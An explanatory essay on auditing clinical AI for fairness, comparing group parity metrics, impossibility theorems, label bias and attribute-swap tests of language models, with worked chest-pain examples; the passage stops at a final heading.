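# Group Parity and Counterfactual Fairness in Auditing Clinical AI

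## Two questions an auditor can ask about a clinical AI system

Clinical AI systems are programs trained on past patients' records, images or notes to help staff make decisions about new patients. A fairness audit looks for differences in how such a system handles patients of different race, sex or age. These are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on them. Auditors can compare rates between groups, such as the shares of women and men whom the system marks as urgent. They can also ask whether one patient's result would change if only that patient's sex or race were different. These two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. The question about one patient also has two readings, which require different tests but often go by the same name.

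### From a record to a decision

Many clinical systems produce risk scores. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) describes one at Stanford Health Care that estimates which patients are likely to be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, so that staff can offer them extra support. Other systems classify images or signals. A second Stanford tool analyses electrocardiograms to find patients who may need an ultrasound scan for a rare thickening of the heart muscle. Large language models take a written description of the case and return advice or a level of urgency. *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (2024), an early test of this use, included the patient's sex and race among the inputs.

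Risk models and image classifiers work in much the same way. The system turns a patient's data into a score, usually an estimated probability of disease between 0 and 1. Someone then picks a threshold, and patients who score above it are referred, scanned or given a bed early.

To train or test the system, its developers also need a record of which past patients had the disease. This record is called the label, and it can be a poor measure of what patients needed. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in machine learning for health, describes the best-known case. The makers of a commercial program for finding patients with complex needs used health-care spending as the label. Spending was lower for Black patients than for similarly ill white patients, so the program missed many Black patients who needed help.

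Someone has to decide what counts as a heart attack, just as someone has to decide what counts as "need", even though a heart attack seems more objective. Doctors diagnose heart attacks partly from troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (2015), Shah, Griffiths and colleagues had two cardiologists independently judge each of 1,126 suspected cases, a very careful way to label them. A larger trial, *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, followed 48,282 patients as ten hospitals adopted a more sensitive test with separate cut-offs: 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. Recorded heart-muscle injury rose by 42 percent in women and 6 percent in men. The hospitals changed the test and the cut-offs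 together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. An auditor who relied on the older records would have underestimated the base rate, the share of a group that has the condition, by far more for women than for men.

Suppose a hospital runs a chest-pain tool on 1,000 women and 1,000 men who arrive at its emergency department. The tool predicts a disease that 100 of the women and 200 of the men have, so the base rates are 10 percent and 20 percent. We assume for now that the labels are correct. The tool gives every patient a score, and staff send those above a threshold for urgent tests.

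### Do the rates match, and would this patient's result change?

An auditor with the results for all 2,000 patients can ask whether a given rate is the same for women and men. It could be the selection rate, which is the share of each group that the tool flags, the share of sick patients in each group whom the tool misses, or the share of patients with the same score in each group who have the disease. Requirements that such rates match are called group parity, and the term means little unless the auditor specifies the rate.

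The other question is about one person. When a woman scores just under the threshold and has to wait, an auditor can ask whether the tool would have flagged her if she had been a man. Matching rates for men and women do not answer this. In the ChatGPT study, one of the models, now old, recommended an electrocardiogram as the first test at nearly the same rate for men (64 percent) and women (65 percent). Yet in a set of five scoring models from the same study, being male raised the risk score by 3.2 percent on average. The similar test rates did not reveal this effect, and whether it is justified is a medical question.

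The phrase "if she had been a man" is hard to interpret. A simple interpretation is to change F to M in her record, leave every other entry alone and run the tool again. This attribute-swap test is easy to run and requires no theory of how sex affects health.

In the more ambitious reading, the auditor asks what her whole record would have looked like had she been male all along. Her troponin level might differ, as might her medication, how a nurse described her symptoms, and whether an earlier doctor had referred her to a cardiologist. Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same after all the resulting changes. To test this, an auditor needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each item in the record comes about.

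Suppose her troponin reading is 20, which is above the limit for women and well below the limit for men used in the ten-hospital trial. After the swap, her record describes a man with an unremarkable blood test, and a lower score might be medically appropriate. But a man with the same heart damage might well have had a higher reading, perhaps above the men's limit of 34. In that case, the edited record differs from the one she would have had as a man, and the tool may score the two differently.

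Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced the term "counterfactual fairness" in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), and they meant the ambitious reading. Their definition holds constant only what does not causally depend on the protected attribute. They warn that it is "substantially different" from comparing two individuals with the same recorded features.

Google's *Fairness*, part of the company's machine-learning course, explains the term with roughly that comparison. Its example is a pair of college applicants with identical qualifications, one from the majority group and one from the minority. If the model accepts both or rejects both, it satisfies counterfactual fairness for that pair. In the example, group membership is unknown for 94 percent of the applicants, so an auditor can't calculate group rates but can still look for matched pairs among the rest. This check compares two different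 people, without editing either applicant's record or asking how either one's life would have gone in the other group.

Like Google, *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives a definition in which all the other attributes stay equal, and it credits this definition to Kusner and colleagues. In *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* (2023), Liu, Ning and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as changing a patient's sex with every other variable unchanged, then object that the result may be a "phantom" who could hardly exist. That is a reasonable objection to editing a record this way, but it doesn't apply to Kusner's definition, under which many of the other variables are supposed to change. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two and call the all-else-equal version "causal discrimination". Wider use of that label would prevent a lot of confusion. Until then, anyone who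 reads that a tool is "counterfactually fair" should check whether the auditor held the other variables fixed.

### Where the questions come from

The attribute swap is much older than machine learning. *Racial discrimination in Britain, 1969-2017* (Heath and Di Stasio, 2019) dates the first British field experiments on racial discrimination by employers to 1967 and 1969. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) reports that civic groups and researchers in the United States worked together on audits of race relations in the 1940s and 1950s. By the 1970s, the federal housing department was sponsoring large studies in which testers looked for homes.

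Researchers can never match two testers exactly, which is one reason many moved to written applications, where they control every word. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, to which they assigned names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. Changing the name doesn't perfectly isolate race, because a name can also signal other things, such as social class, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names.

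Researchers have tested doctors in the same way. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) showed 720 physicians scripted interviews in which actors played patients with chest pain, and asked the physicians what they would recommend. The study became famous, but *1999 NEJM Article on Physician Racial, Gender Bias Stirs Controversy*, a retrospective from Penn LDI, the health-policy institute behind the work, lists criticism of its statistics, reporting and interpretation. The study is therefore safer to cite for its design than for the size of any bias. A more recent experiment, *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (2021), compared clinicians' responses to a white male patient and a Black female patient. The clinicians' diagnostic assessments were about equally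 accurate for both, but they recommended immediate referral to the emergency department, as guidelines called for, in 22 percent of responses for the man and 14 percent for the woman.

All of these are experiments, in which the researcher changes something and observes what happens. In social science, "audit" means this kind of experiment. Vecchione and colleagues point out that people now use the word for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that only observe. A comparison of rates in hospital data is an audit only in this looser sense.

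Comparing rates between groups comes from the testing of students and job applicants. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, people wanted to know whether standard tests discriminated in ways the new law forbade. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the attempts to define such discrimination mathematically. Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of a group. In 1971 Richard Darlington briefly described a criterion that required no correlation between group and test score. Hutchinson and Mitchell equate this with demographic parity, the modern requirement that groups be selected at equal rates. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a test should select the same share of the people in each group who would succeed.

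The disagreements about fairness are also old. Robert Thorndike, another of the testing researchers, saw that a definition of fairness based on individuals' predicted results and one based on the results of groups "will always be in conflict". The research mostly stopped after 1976, and Cole later called its results "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found an agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

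Kusner and colleagues applied the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation to fairness, using the prediction of success in law school as their demonstration. Clinical researchers have been slow to adopt this approach. In their review, Gao and colleagues have to explain most of the causal definitions with toy examples because they lack real clinical ones.

### What auditors use now

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) set out to list every fairness metric for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. They screened 820 records published between 2014 and 2024 and found 63 metrics in 42 studies. Of these metrics, 61 compare groups and two compare individuals. Forty-eight compare how well the model performs in each group, which makes sense only if the auditor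 trusts the labels. Only 19 of the 63 were designed explicitly for health care.

The count of 61 against two is weak evidence of what auditors do in practice, because Matos and colleagues catalogued definitions, not their use in audits. They also excluded causal definitions that require counterfactual predictions, so counterfactual fairness could not have made the list however many auditors used it.

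*Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023) systematically reviewed 20 studies that looked for bias in models built on electronic health records. Twelve of them used fairness metrics, and all twelve used group metrics, most often comparisons of error rates. The sample is small, but it also suggests that group metrics are the usual choice in practice. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 health-care studies that assessed group fairness and found that 67 percent defined groups by sex, 64 percent by race or ethnicity and 36 percent by age.

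Convenience explains much of this. *Algorithmic fairness audits in intensive care medicine* (2022) proposes a standard audit that starts with age and gender because hospitals already have those data. An auditor can calculate any of the usual group metrics from the model's predictions, the recorded outcomes and each patient's group. Individual metrics require an agreed measure of how similar two patients are, and counterfactual fairness requires the causal model, which somebody has to build and defend. Liu and colleagues add that group metrics suit hospital leaders and public-health planners, who are responsible for whole populations, while individual metrics are closer to the decision a clinician makes about a single patient.

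## Comparing groups by selection rate, error rate and calibration

To compare groups, an auditor sorts the patients in each group into four categories, by whether they were ill and whether the tool flagged them, and counts the patients in each category. Most group metrics are ratios of these counts, and they give different results because their denominators differ.

In the earlier chest-pain example, 100 of the 1,000 women and 200 of the 1,000 men are ill. Suppose the tool flags 80 percent of the ill patients and 10 percent of the healthy ones in both sexes.

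| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Ill, not flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 810 | 720 |
| Total flagged | 170 | 240 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 47% | 67% |

Whether this tool is fair to women depends on the measure. It finds the same share of ill women as of ill men, and it sends the same share of healthy women as of healthy men for needless tests. But it flags fewer women than men, and most of the women it flags are not ill.

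### What each requirement protects

In the formulas below, $A$ is the patient's group ($w$ or $m$), $Y$ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, $\hat{Y}$ is 1 if the tool flags the patient, and $S$ is the score. The vertical bar means "among".

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=w) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m)$$

The chest-pain tool fails demographic parity because it flags 17 percent of one group and 24 percent of the other. Demographic parity protects patients from belonging to a group that the tool flags less often, whatever the reason. It takes no account of who is ill, which people sometimes miss. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two groups that develop sepsis at equal rates, but those are base rates, which no tool controls. Demographic parity compares how often patients in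 each group set off the alert. Gao and colleagues report that health researchers seldom use it because so many diseases are more common in one group than another (multiple sclerosis in women, for example). They do describe one use, in which researchers checked whether models of heart-failure patients' length of stay and risk of death marked patients of different ethnic groups as high risk equally often. The researchers found disparities, particularly in models that left out social circumstances.

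Equalized odds compares the ill with the ill and the healthy with the healthy:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=w) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=m), \quad y = 0, 1$$

With $y=1$ this is the true-positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity, and with $y=0$ it is the false-positive rate (FPR). The chest-pain tool passes on both, so an ill woman is no more likely to be missed than an ill man, and a healthy woman is no more likely than a healthy man to get tests she doesn't need. Sometimes only one of the two rates matters much. Gao and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray models that concentrated on missed disease, which was more common in groups including Hispanic women. Other researchers wanted both rates to be equal across groups for rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, since a missed infection means too little monitoring and a false alarm means more testing.

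Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, starts from the flag and looks at how often it is right:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=w) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=m)$$

This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). The tool falls far short of predictive parity, with a PPV of 47 percent for one group and 67 percent for the other. Predictive parity protects patients from flags that are less likely to be correct for their group. Clinicians notice when alarms are usually false, and Gao and colleagues warn that they may start to ignore a mammogram-reading tool's marks for women in their forties if those marks are less reliable at that age.

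Calibration within groups makes a similar demand of every score, not just of the flag:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=w) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=m) \quad \text{for every } s$$

People often also want the score to match the true risk, so that 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 30 percent are ill. Calibration lets a doctor interpret the score the same way for every patient.

A score can be calibrated in two groups and still have a different predictive value in each, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose staff flag everyone who scores above 25 percent, and the flagged patients all score either 30 or 90 percent, with the scores calibrated for both sexes. If 80 of every 100 flagged women have the lower score, then 42 of the 100 are ill. If flagged men divide evenly between the two scores, 60 of every 100 are ill, so a flag has a higher predictive value for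 men.

### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The mathematics here came out of an argument about COMPAS, a program used in criminal courts to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova explained how, using the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, where 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white ones had reoffended.

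Her explanation is one line of algebra. Take $n$ patients, of whom a share $p$ are ill. The tool flags $n \times p \times \mathrm{TPR}$ ill patients. For each of them it also flags $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ healthy ones, simply because of what PPV means. Multiply the two to get the number of false alarms, then divide by the $n(1-p)$ healthy patients:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times \mathrm{TPR}$$

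For the women in the table this gives $1/9 \times 90/80 \times 0.8$, and for the men $1/4 \times 80/160 \times 0.8$. Both equal 0.10, as expected.

The identity holds for any tool in any group. Its first factor, the odds of disease, is 1/9 for women and 1/4 for men, and redesigning the tool can't change these odds. So if PPV and TPR are the same in both sexes, the men's false-positive rate must be 2.25 times the women's, unless the tool produces no false positives.

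Suppose the hospital tries a different tool, which gives only two scores, 55 percent and 5 percent, both accurate for both sexes. It gives the high score to 100 women and 300 men, and staff flag them all. Flagged women and men now have the same 55 percent chance of being ill, so the hospital has gained equal predictive value. But the tool finds 55 of the 100 ill women and 165 of the 200 ill men. It misses 45 percent of the ill women and under 18 percent of the ill men, so the hospital no longer has equalized odds.

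Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. A group with base rate $p$ has a selection rate of $p \times \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \times \mathrm{FPR}$. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$. In the chest-pain example, this is $0.10 \times 0.70$, or 7 percentage points. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that this difference disappears only if TPR equals FPR. Such a tool is useless because it flags healthy people as often as ill ones.

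*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about scores without a threshold. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, ill people have the same average score in each group, and healthy people also have the same average score in each group. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

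The reason is fairly easy to see. Let $x$ be the average score of healthy patients and $y$ that of ill patients, the same in both sexes. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of ill people in each group, so $p \times y + (1-p) \times x = p$. Rearranged, that is

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

For women, $x$ must be one ninth of $1-y$, and for men it must be one quarter of $1-y$. Only $y=1$ and $x=0$ satisfy both, which means every ill patient scores 1 and every healthy patient scores 0.

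Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The size of the conflict therefore depends on the disease and the groups, and sometimes it is small. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports an audit of 62,285 cases. In every racial and ethnic group, the model missed between 37 and 41 percent of readmissions, and between 28 and 30 percent of its flags were correct. The model is close to parity on both measures, but it is often wrong in every group.

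Calibration and equal error rates can hold together if calibration is required of the score and equal error rates only of the decision that staff make from it, as in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020). The common summary of these theorems, "calibration and equal error rates are incompatible", is therefore too strong. The chest-pain tool can satisfy both requirements. Suppose each patient's score is the share of patients of the same sex and flag status who are ill. Flagged women then score 47 percent, flagged men 67 percent, unflagged women 2.4 percent and unflagged men 5.3 percent. These scores are calibrated, and any shared threshold between 5.3 and 47 percent reproduces the original decisions, with equal error rates. However, the score is very coarse, and the predictive values remain unequal, as the identity requires.

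Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) are more pessimistic in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They found that calibrated probabilities are compatible with equality between groups on only one error measure, such as the false-negative rate, and that any method of achieving this does no better than replacing some of an existing model's predictions at random. I doubt many patients would accept such random replacement as fair.

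The choice of fairness requirement also affects how well a repair appears to work. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes attempts to adjust the decisions of finished models. For one model built on MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, imposing demographic parity closed 81 percent of the gap in selection rates, while imposing equalized odds closed only 12 percent of the gap in error rates. For a model of students' results, the corresponding figures were 9 percent and 64 percent. Reporting only one of these figures could make the same technique look like a success or a failure.

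### Catching harm that never mentions race

An auditor can compute group metrics without a causal model and check them against what happened to real patients. These metrics can also reveal harm from a system that has no access to the protected attribute. The standard example is the care-management program described earlier, which used spending as its label.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that predicted each patient's future costs from insurance claims and did not use race as an input. In the American health systems that used the program, patients with scores in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for extra help.

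The researchers had the scores and the medical records, which outsiders rarely get, so they could compare Black and white patients with the same score. The program did well when judged by cost, since patients with equal scores went on to cost about the same, whatever their race. But it did poorly when judged by health. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the patients who got extra help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

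So the program was calibrated within groups for cost, which was its label, but miscalibrated for need, which was what the hospital cared about. An auditor with only the cost data would have passed it. The researchers could detect the miscalibration because they had a second measure of need.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. Reviewers now call this fault "label bias", but fairness checks have been slower to spread. Gao and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies that used machine learning to identify patients' conditions from health records. Only 5 percent of those studies assessed fairness.

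Labels can also be missing, which affects some of the four requirements more than others. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that demographic parity needs only the predictions, whereas error rates and calibration need the true outcome even for people with a negative prediction. In a hospital, those people get fewer tests. Suppose the chest-pain tool misses 20 ill women and doctors later diagnose only ten of them. The records show that it found 80 of 90 ill women, a sensitivity of 89 percent instead of the true 80 percent. If doctors later diagnose all 40 of the ill men it missed, the men's figure stays at 80 percent. An auditor would conclude that the tool serves women better, because the hospital never diagnosed the other ten women.

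Faulty instruments have the same effect. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. An auditor who used the oximeter reading as the label would count the patients with missed low oxygen as healthy.

The best response is to collect better outcome data, for instance by giving the definitive test to a random sample of the patients the tool did not flag. This costs money, but further statistical analysis of the same records can't replace it.

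### When equal selection rates make sense

A more basic objection to demographic parity is that even a perfect tool can violate it. A chest-pain tool that flagged the 100 ill women and the 200 ill men, and nobody else, would flag 10 percent of women and 20 percent of men. To bring both rates to 15 percent, the hospital would have to flag 50 healthy women and send 50 ill men away.

For this reason, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, reject demographic parity in tasks where accurate prediction helps the patient. They prefer equalized odds, which a perfectly accurate tool satisfies, and propose a version of it for individuals.

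The objection depends on what a flagged patient receives. An urgent heart test is good for someone with heart disease and mostly a nuisance for someone without it. But nearly everyone would welcome a call from a nurse after discharge or help with transport. If the benefit doesn't depend on the predicted outcome, a difference in base rates is a poor reason to give one group less of it. Chouldechova similarly calls demographic parity well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

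Selection rates are also useful when the labels aren't trusted. A gap in selection rates between women and men gives the auditor a reason to check whether the base rates really differ or whether doctors have been missing the disease in women, though the gap alone doesn't show that the tool is unfair.

### Who disappears in an average

A tool can select women and men at equal rates, and Black and white patients at equal rates, yet flag few or no Black women. Suppose a hospital sees 500 patients in each of the four combinations of race and sex. The tool flags 40 percent of white women and 40 percent of Black men, and no one else. The selection rate is then 20 percent for women, men, Black patients and white patients, so an audit that compares the sexes and races separately would show no disparity.

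*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) discusses this problem using the term Kearns and colleagues coined, "fairness gerrymandering". They propose requiring parity across every subgroup that the protected attributes can define. However, the number of subgroups grows very quickly, and many contain too few people for a reliable rate, so Kearns and colleagues weight each disparity by the size of the subgroup. This reduces noise, but it also means that a serious problem in a very small group counts for little.

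Without such a safeguard, small groups can dominate the result. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a gap in error rates of 1.000, the largest possible, for one model of COMPAS data. Leaving out the small groups reduces the gap to 0.296.

The opposite mistake is to take a finding of no significant disparity as evidence that the model treats everyone equally. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests an auditing method on synthetic patients, shows that an audit can also produce this finding because the smallest group is too small to reveal a difference. An audit should therefore report the number of patients in each group and the range of gaps that the data cannot rule out.

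Even a perfect subgroup audit still compares averages, so it leaves the question about one particular woman open.

### Does a gap mean that the model is at fault?

Disaggregated evaluation means computing a model's performance separately for each group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that many auditors are wrong to treat any gap it reveals as a fault, even when the data are plentiful and representative and the model predicts as well as the available information allows.

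The two-score tool shows why. Its scores are accurate for both sexes, and we can suppose that nothing else in the record would improve them. Yet it finds 55 percent of ill women and 82.5 percent of ill men. It misses a larger share of the women because only 100 women have obvious signs of disease, compared with 300 men, and nearly half of the ill women have no signs that set them apart from other patients.

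This also explains why two papers seem to disagree. The 2019 paper on counterfactual reasoning says that "the optimal predictor satisfies equalized odds", while the 2025 paper says that optimal models generally do not. "Optimal" has to mean always right in the 2019 paper, whereas in the 2025 paper it means the best that anyone can do with the data. Hospitals can only buy models that are optimal in the 2025 paper's sense.

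For such cases the 2025 paper proposes a controlled evaluation. The auditor compares women with the whole patient population, rather than with men, after reweighting the population to have the same mix of some chosen characteristic as the women. With the two-score tool, the auditor would reweight the population until one patient in ten had the high score. Sensitivity in the reweighted population is then 55 percent, the same as for women, so the mix of patients accounts for the whole gap. A gap that remained after the auditor matched all the recorded features would suggest that sex carries information about the disease that the rest of the record lacks.

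Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model can also pass, which is a serious weakness of the method. If a tool ignores a symptom that is common in ill women, matching on the recorded features can make the resulting gap seem to come from differences between patients rather than from the tool. Their experiments on real data used American census records to predict income and public health insurance, so the evidence that the method is useful in hospitals still comes mostly from theory and simulation. A gap that does come from differences between patients can still need fixing. For example, if ill women look like everyone else because the hospital uses a test that suits men, the hospital should change the test.

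### When equal rates make care worse

A hospital could close the two-score tool's gap in sensitivity by no longer flagging 100 of the 300 high-scoring men, chosen at random. The tool would then flag 110 of the 200 ill men, or 55 percent, the same share as for ill women. Philosophers call this levelling down, because 55 more ill men would go without urgent tests and no woman would be better off.

Enforcing parity can also make real clinical models worse. In *An empirical characterization of fair machine learning for clinical risk prediction* (2021), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained models with a penalty for differences between groups' predictions, using several health-care databases, outcomes and protected attributes. The penalty worsened performance within groups on several measures in almost every case, and its effects on calibration were inconsistent.

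*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) gives a starker example from models that predict deaths in hospital. After one intervention changed how much weight each patient carried in training, false alarms fell almost to zero in every group because the model had mostly stopped predicting deaths. Its median sensitivity ranged from about 15 to 45 percent across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70 to 96 percent for the original model and the other interventions. An auditor who reported only false alarms would miss this loss of sensitivity.

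These results are evidence against adjusting a model to enforce parity, but much weaker evidence against measuring parity. An auditor who finds a gap can recommend a better blood test or more data on women. The evidence is also limited because all these studies measure performance against recorded labels. Where those labels are biased, some of the apparent loss in performance may be no loss to patients.

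Still, an audit ought to be able to tell an improvement from levelling down, and a gap between two rates can't do that. Net benefit can. It counts the ill patients whom the tool finds and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same currency:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $t$ is the risk at which a test becomes worthwhile. If doctors would test anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of disease, they accept nine false alarms for each case they find, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a case found.

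At that exchange rate, the two-score tool has a net benefit of 50 cases per 1,000 women (55 found, minus 45 false alarms divided by nine) and 150 per 1,000 men. Dropping the 100 men cuts the men's net benefit to 100 and leaves the women's at 50. The hospital could instead raise women's sensitivity to 82.5 percent by flagging 550 low-scoring women at random, but over 500 of them would be healthy, and the women's net benefit would fall to about 19. Both changes equalize sensitivity but lower net benefit. Information that separates the ill women from the healthy ones would help. Reich and Vijaykumar reach a compatible conclusion by different reasoning, finding that more informative data make it easier to reconcile calibration with equal error rates and that removing data makes it harder.

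Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose comparing net benefit between groups, partly because the usual fairness methods often worsen results for groups that a model already serves well. Outside the fairness literature, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers 32 performance measures and includes a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, among the few it calls essential to report, along with a calibration plot.

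Even a perfect tool would score 100 per 1,000 for women and 200 for men, because more of the men are ill, so equal net benefit would be a strange target. It makes more sense to check whether a change to the tool raises or lowers each group's net benefit, and how far each group is from its own maximum. The two-score tool achieves half of the maximum for women and three quarters for men, which is a good reason to improve it for women first.

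The choice of $t$ is a value judgement, and the right value may differ between patients. An invasive follow-up test is riskier for a frail patient of 85 than for a healthy one of 50, so using a single $t$ can misstate the benefit to one of them. Net benefit also depends on the recorded outcomes, so if a woman's heart attack is not recorded, correctly detecting it counts as a false positive.

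## The attribute-swap test, which changes one detail in the record

When an attribute swap changes a system's decision, the system may be treating patients differently because of their race or sex. Researchers have tested dozens of language models this way on medical cases. Their results conflict, partly because a language model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to the patient.

### Two versions of every patient

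The auditor first chooses cases, which can be real emergency records, exam questions or short written descriptions (vignettes). The auditor then removes cases where the detail can't simply be swapped, such as a man with prostate cancer, and cases where sex or race is a legitimate clue to the diagnosis. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, started from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and kept 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should make no difference. It isn't always clear which cases to remove. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, kept a case of sickle cell disease, which in the United States is much more common in Black people, and then checked that their conclusions held without it.

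Next the auditor writes the paired versions. The simplest edit replaces "a 38-year-old White woman" with "a 38-year-old Black woman". To change the patient's sex in a longer note, the auditor also has to change every pronoun that refers to the patient. Some auditors leave race and sex unstated and change the patient's name instead.

The auditor then runs the system on both versions. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The auditor can limit the effect of this randomness by running each version several times, or by using the same seed, the number that determines the random choices, for both versions.

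Suppose the hospital in the chest-pain example tries a language model that reads nurses' notes and marks each case as urgent or not. The auditor takes 1,000 notes, writes each as a woman's and as a man's, and counts the pairs of decisions:

| | Urgent as a man | Not urgent as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent as a woman | 120 | 30 |
| Not urgent as a woman | 50 | 800 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Here it is (50 + 30)/1,000, or 8 percent. The directional ratio is the number of changed decisions that disadvantage one group divided by the number that disadvantage the other. Here, 50 changes disadvantage women and 30 disadvantage men, so the ratio is about 1.7.

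If 40 decisions had changed in each direction, the flip rate would still be 8 percent, but the ratio would be 1. The model would have marked equal numbers of women's and men's versions as urgent, so comparing selection rates would have shown no difference, even though the decision changed for 80 patients.

The auditor needs a third number, the noise floor, which is the flip rate from changes that should not matter. If the auditor runs the 1,000 unedited notes twice and 60 decisions change, most of the 8 percent could be ordinary instability. Young and Matthews cite a study of a clinical AI agent that changed its action in 8.7 percent of pairs of identical runs. The figure was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for caution over controlled drugs, so an auditor can't apply the noise floor from one kind of decision to another. Across six models, the overall floor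 ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. That range overlaps with the gender-swap flip rates of 9.9 to 43.8 percent in EQUITRIAGE, an earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews.

### Cheap to run, with no correct answers needed

Unlike error rates and calibration, an attribute swap doesn't depend on the labels, because it compares the system's decisions on two versions of the same record. Each patient is also her own control, so differences in age or illness between the women and men in the sample can't explain the result.

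Human doctors are harder to test this way. A physician who reads the same case twice, once about a man and once about a woman, will probably notice. Researchers therefore tend to show the versions to different physicians, which requires many participants (720 in the 1999 study of chest pain). A language model that receives each version in a separate session has no memory of the other. Testing a model is also cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for more than 37,000 responses from commercially hosted models.

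A system that is equally wrong about everyone will pass the attribute-swap test. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for consumers. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a summary of the same test, reports no significant effects of race or gender. An audit that only compared answers across those swaps would have missed that the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the true emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

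### Do the answers change?

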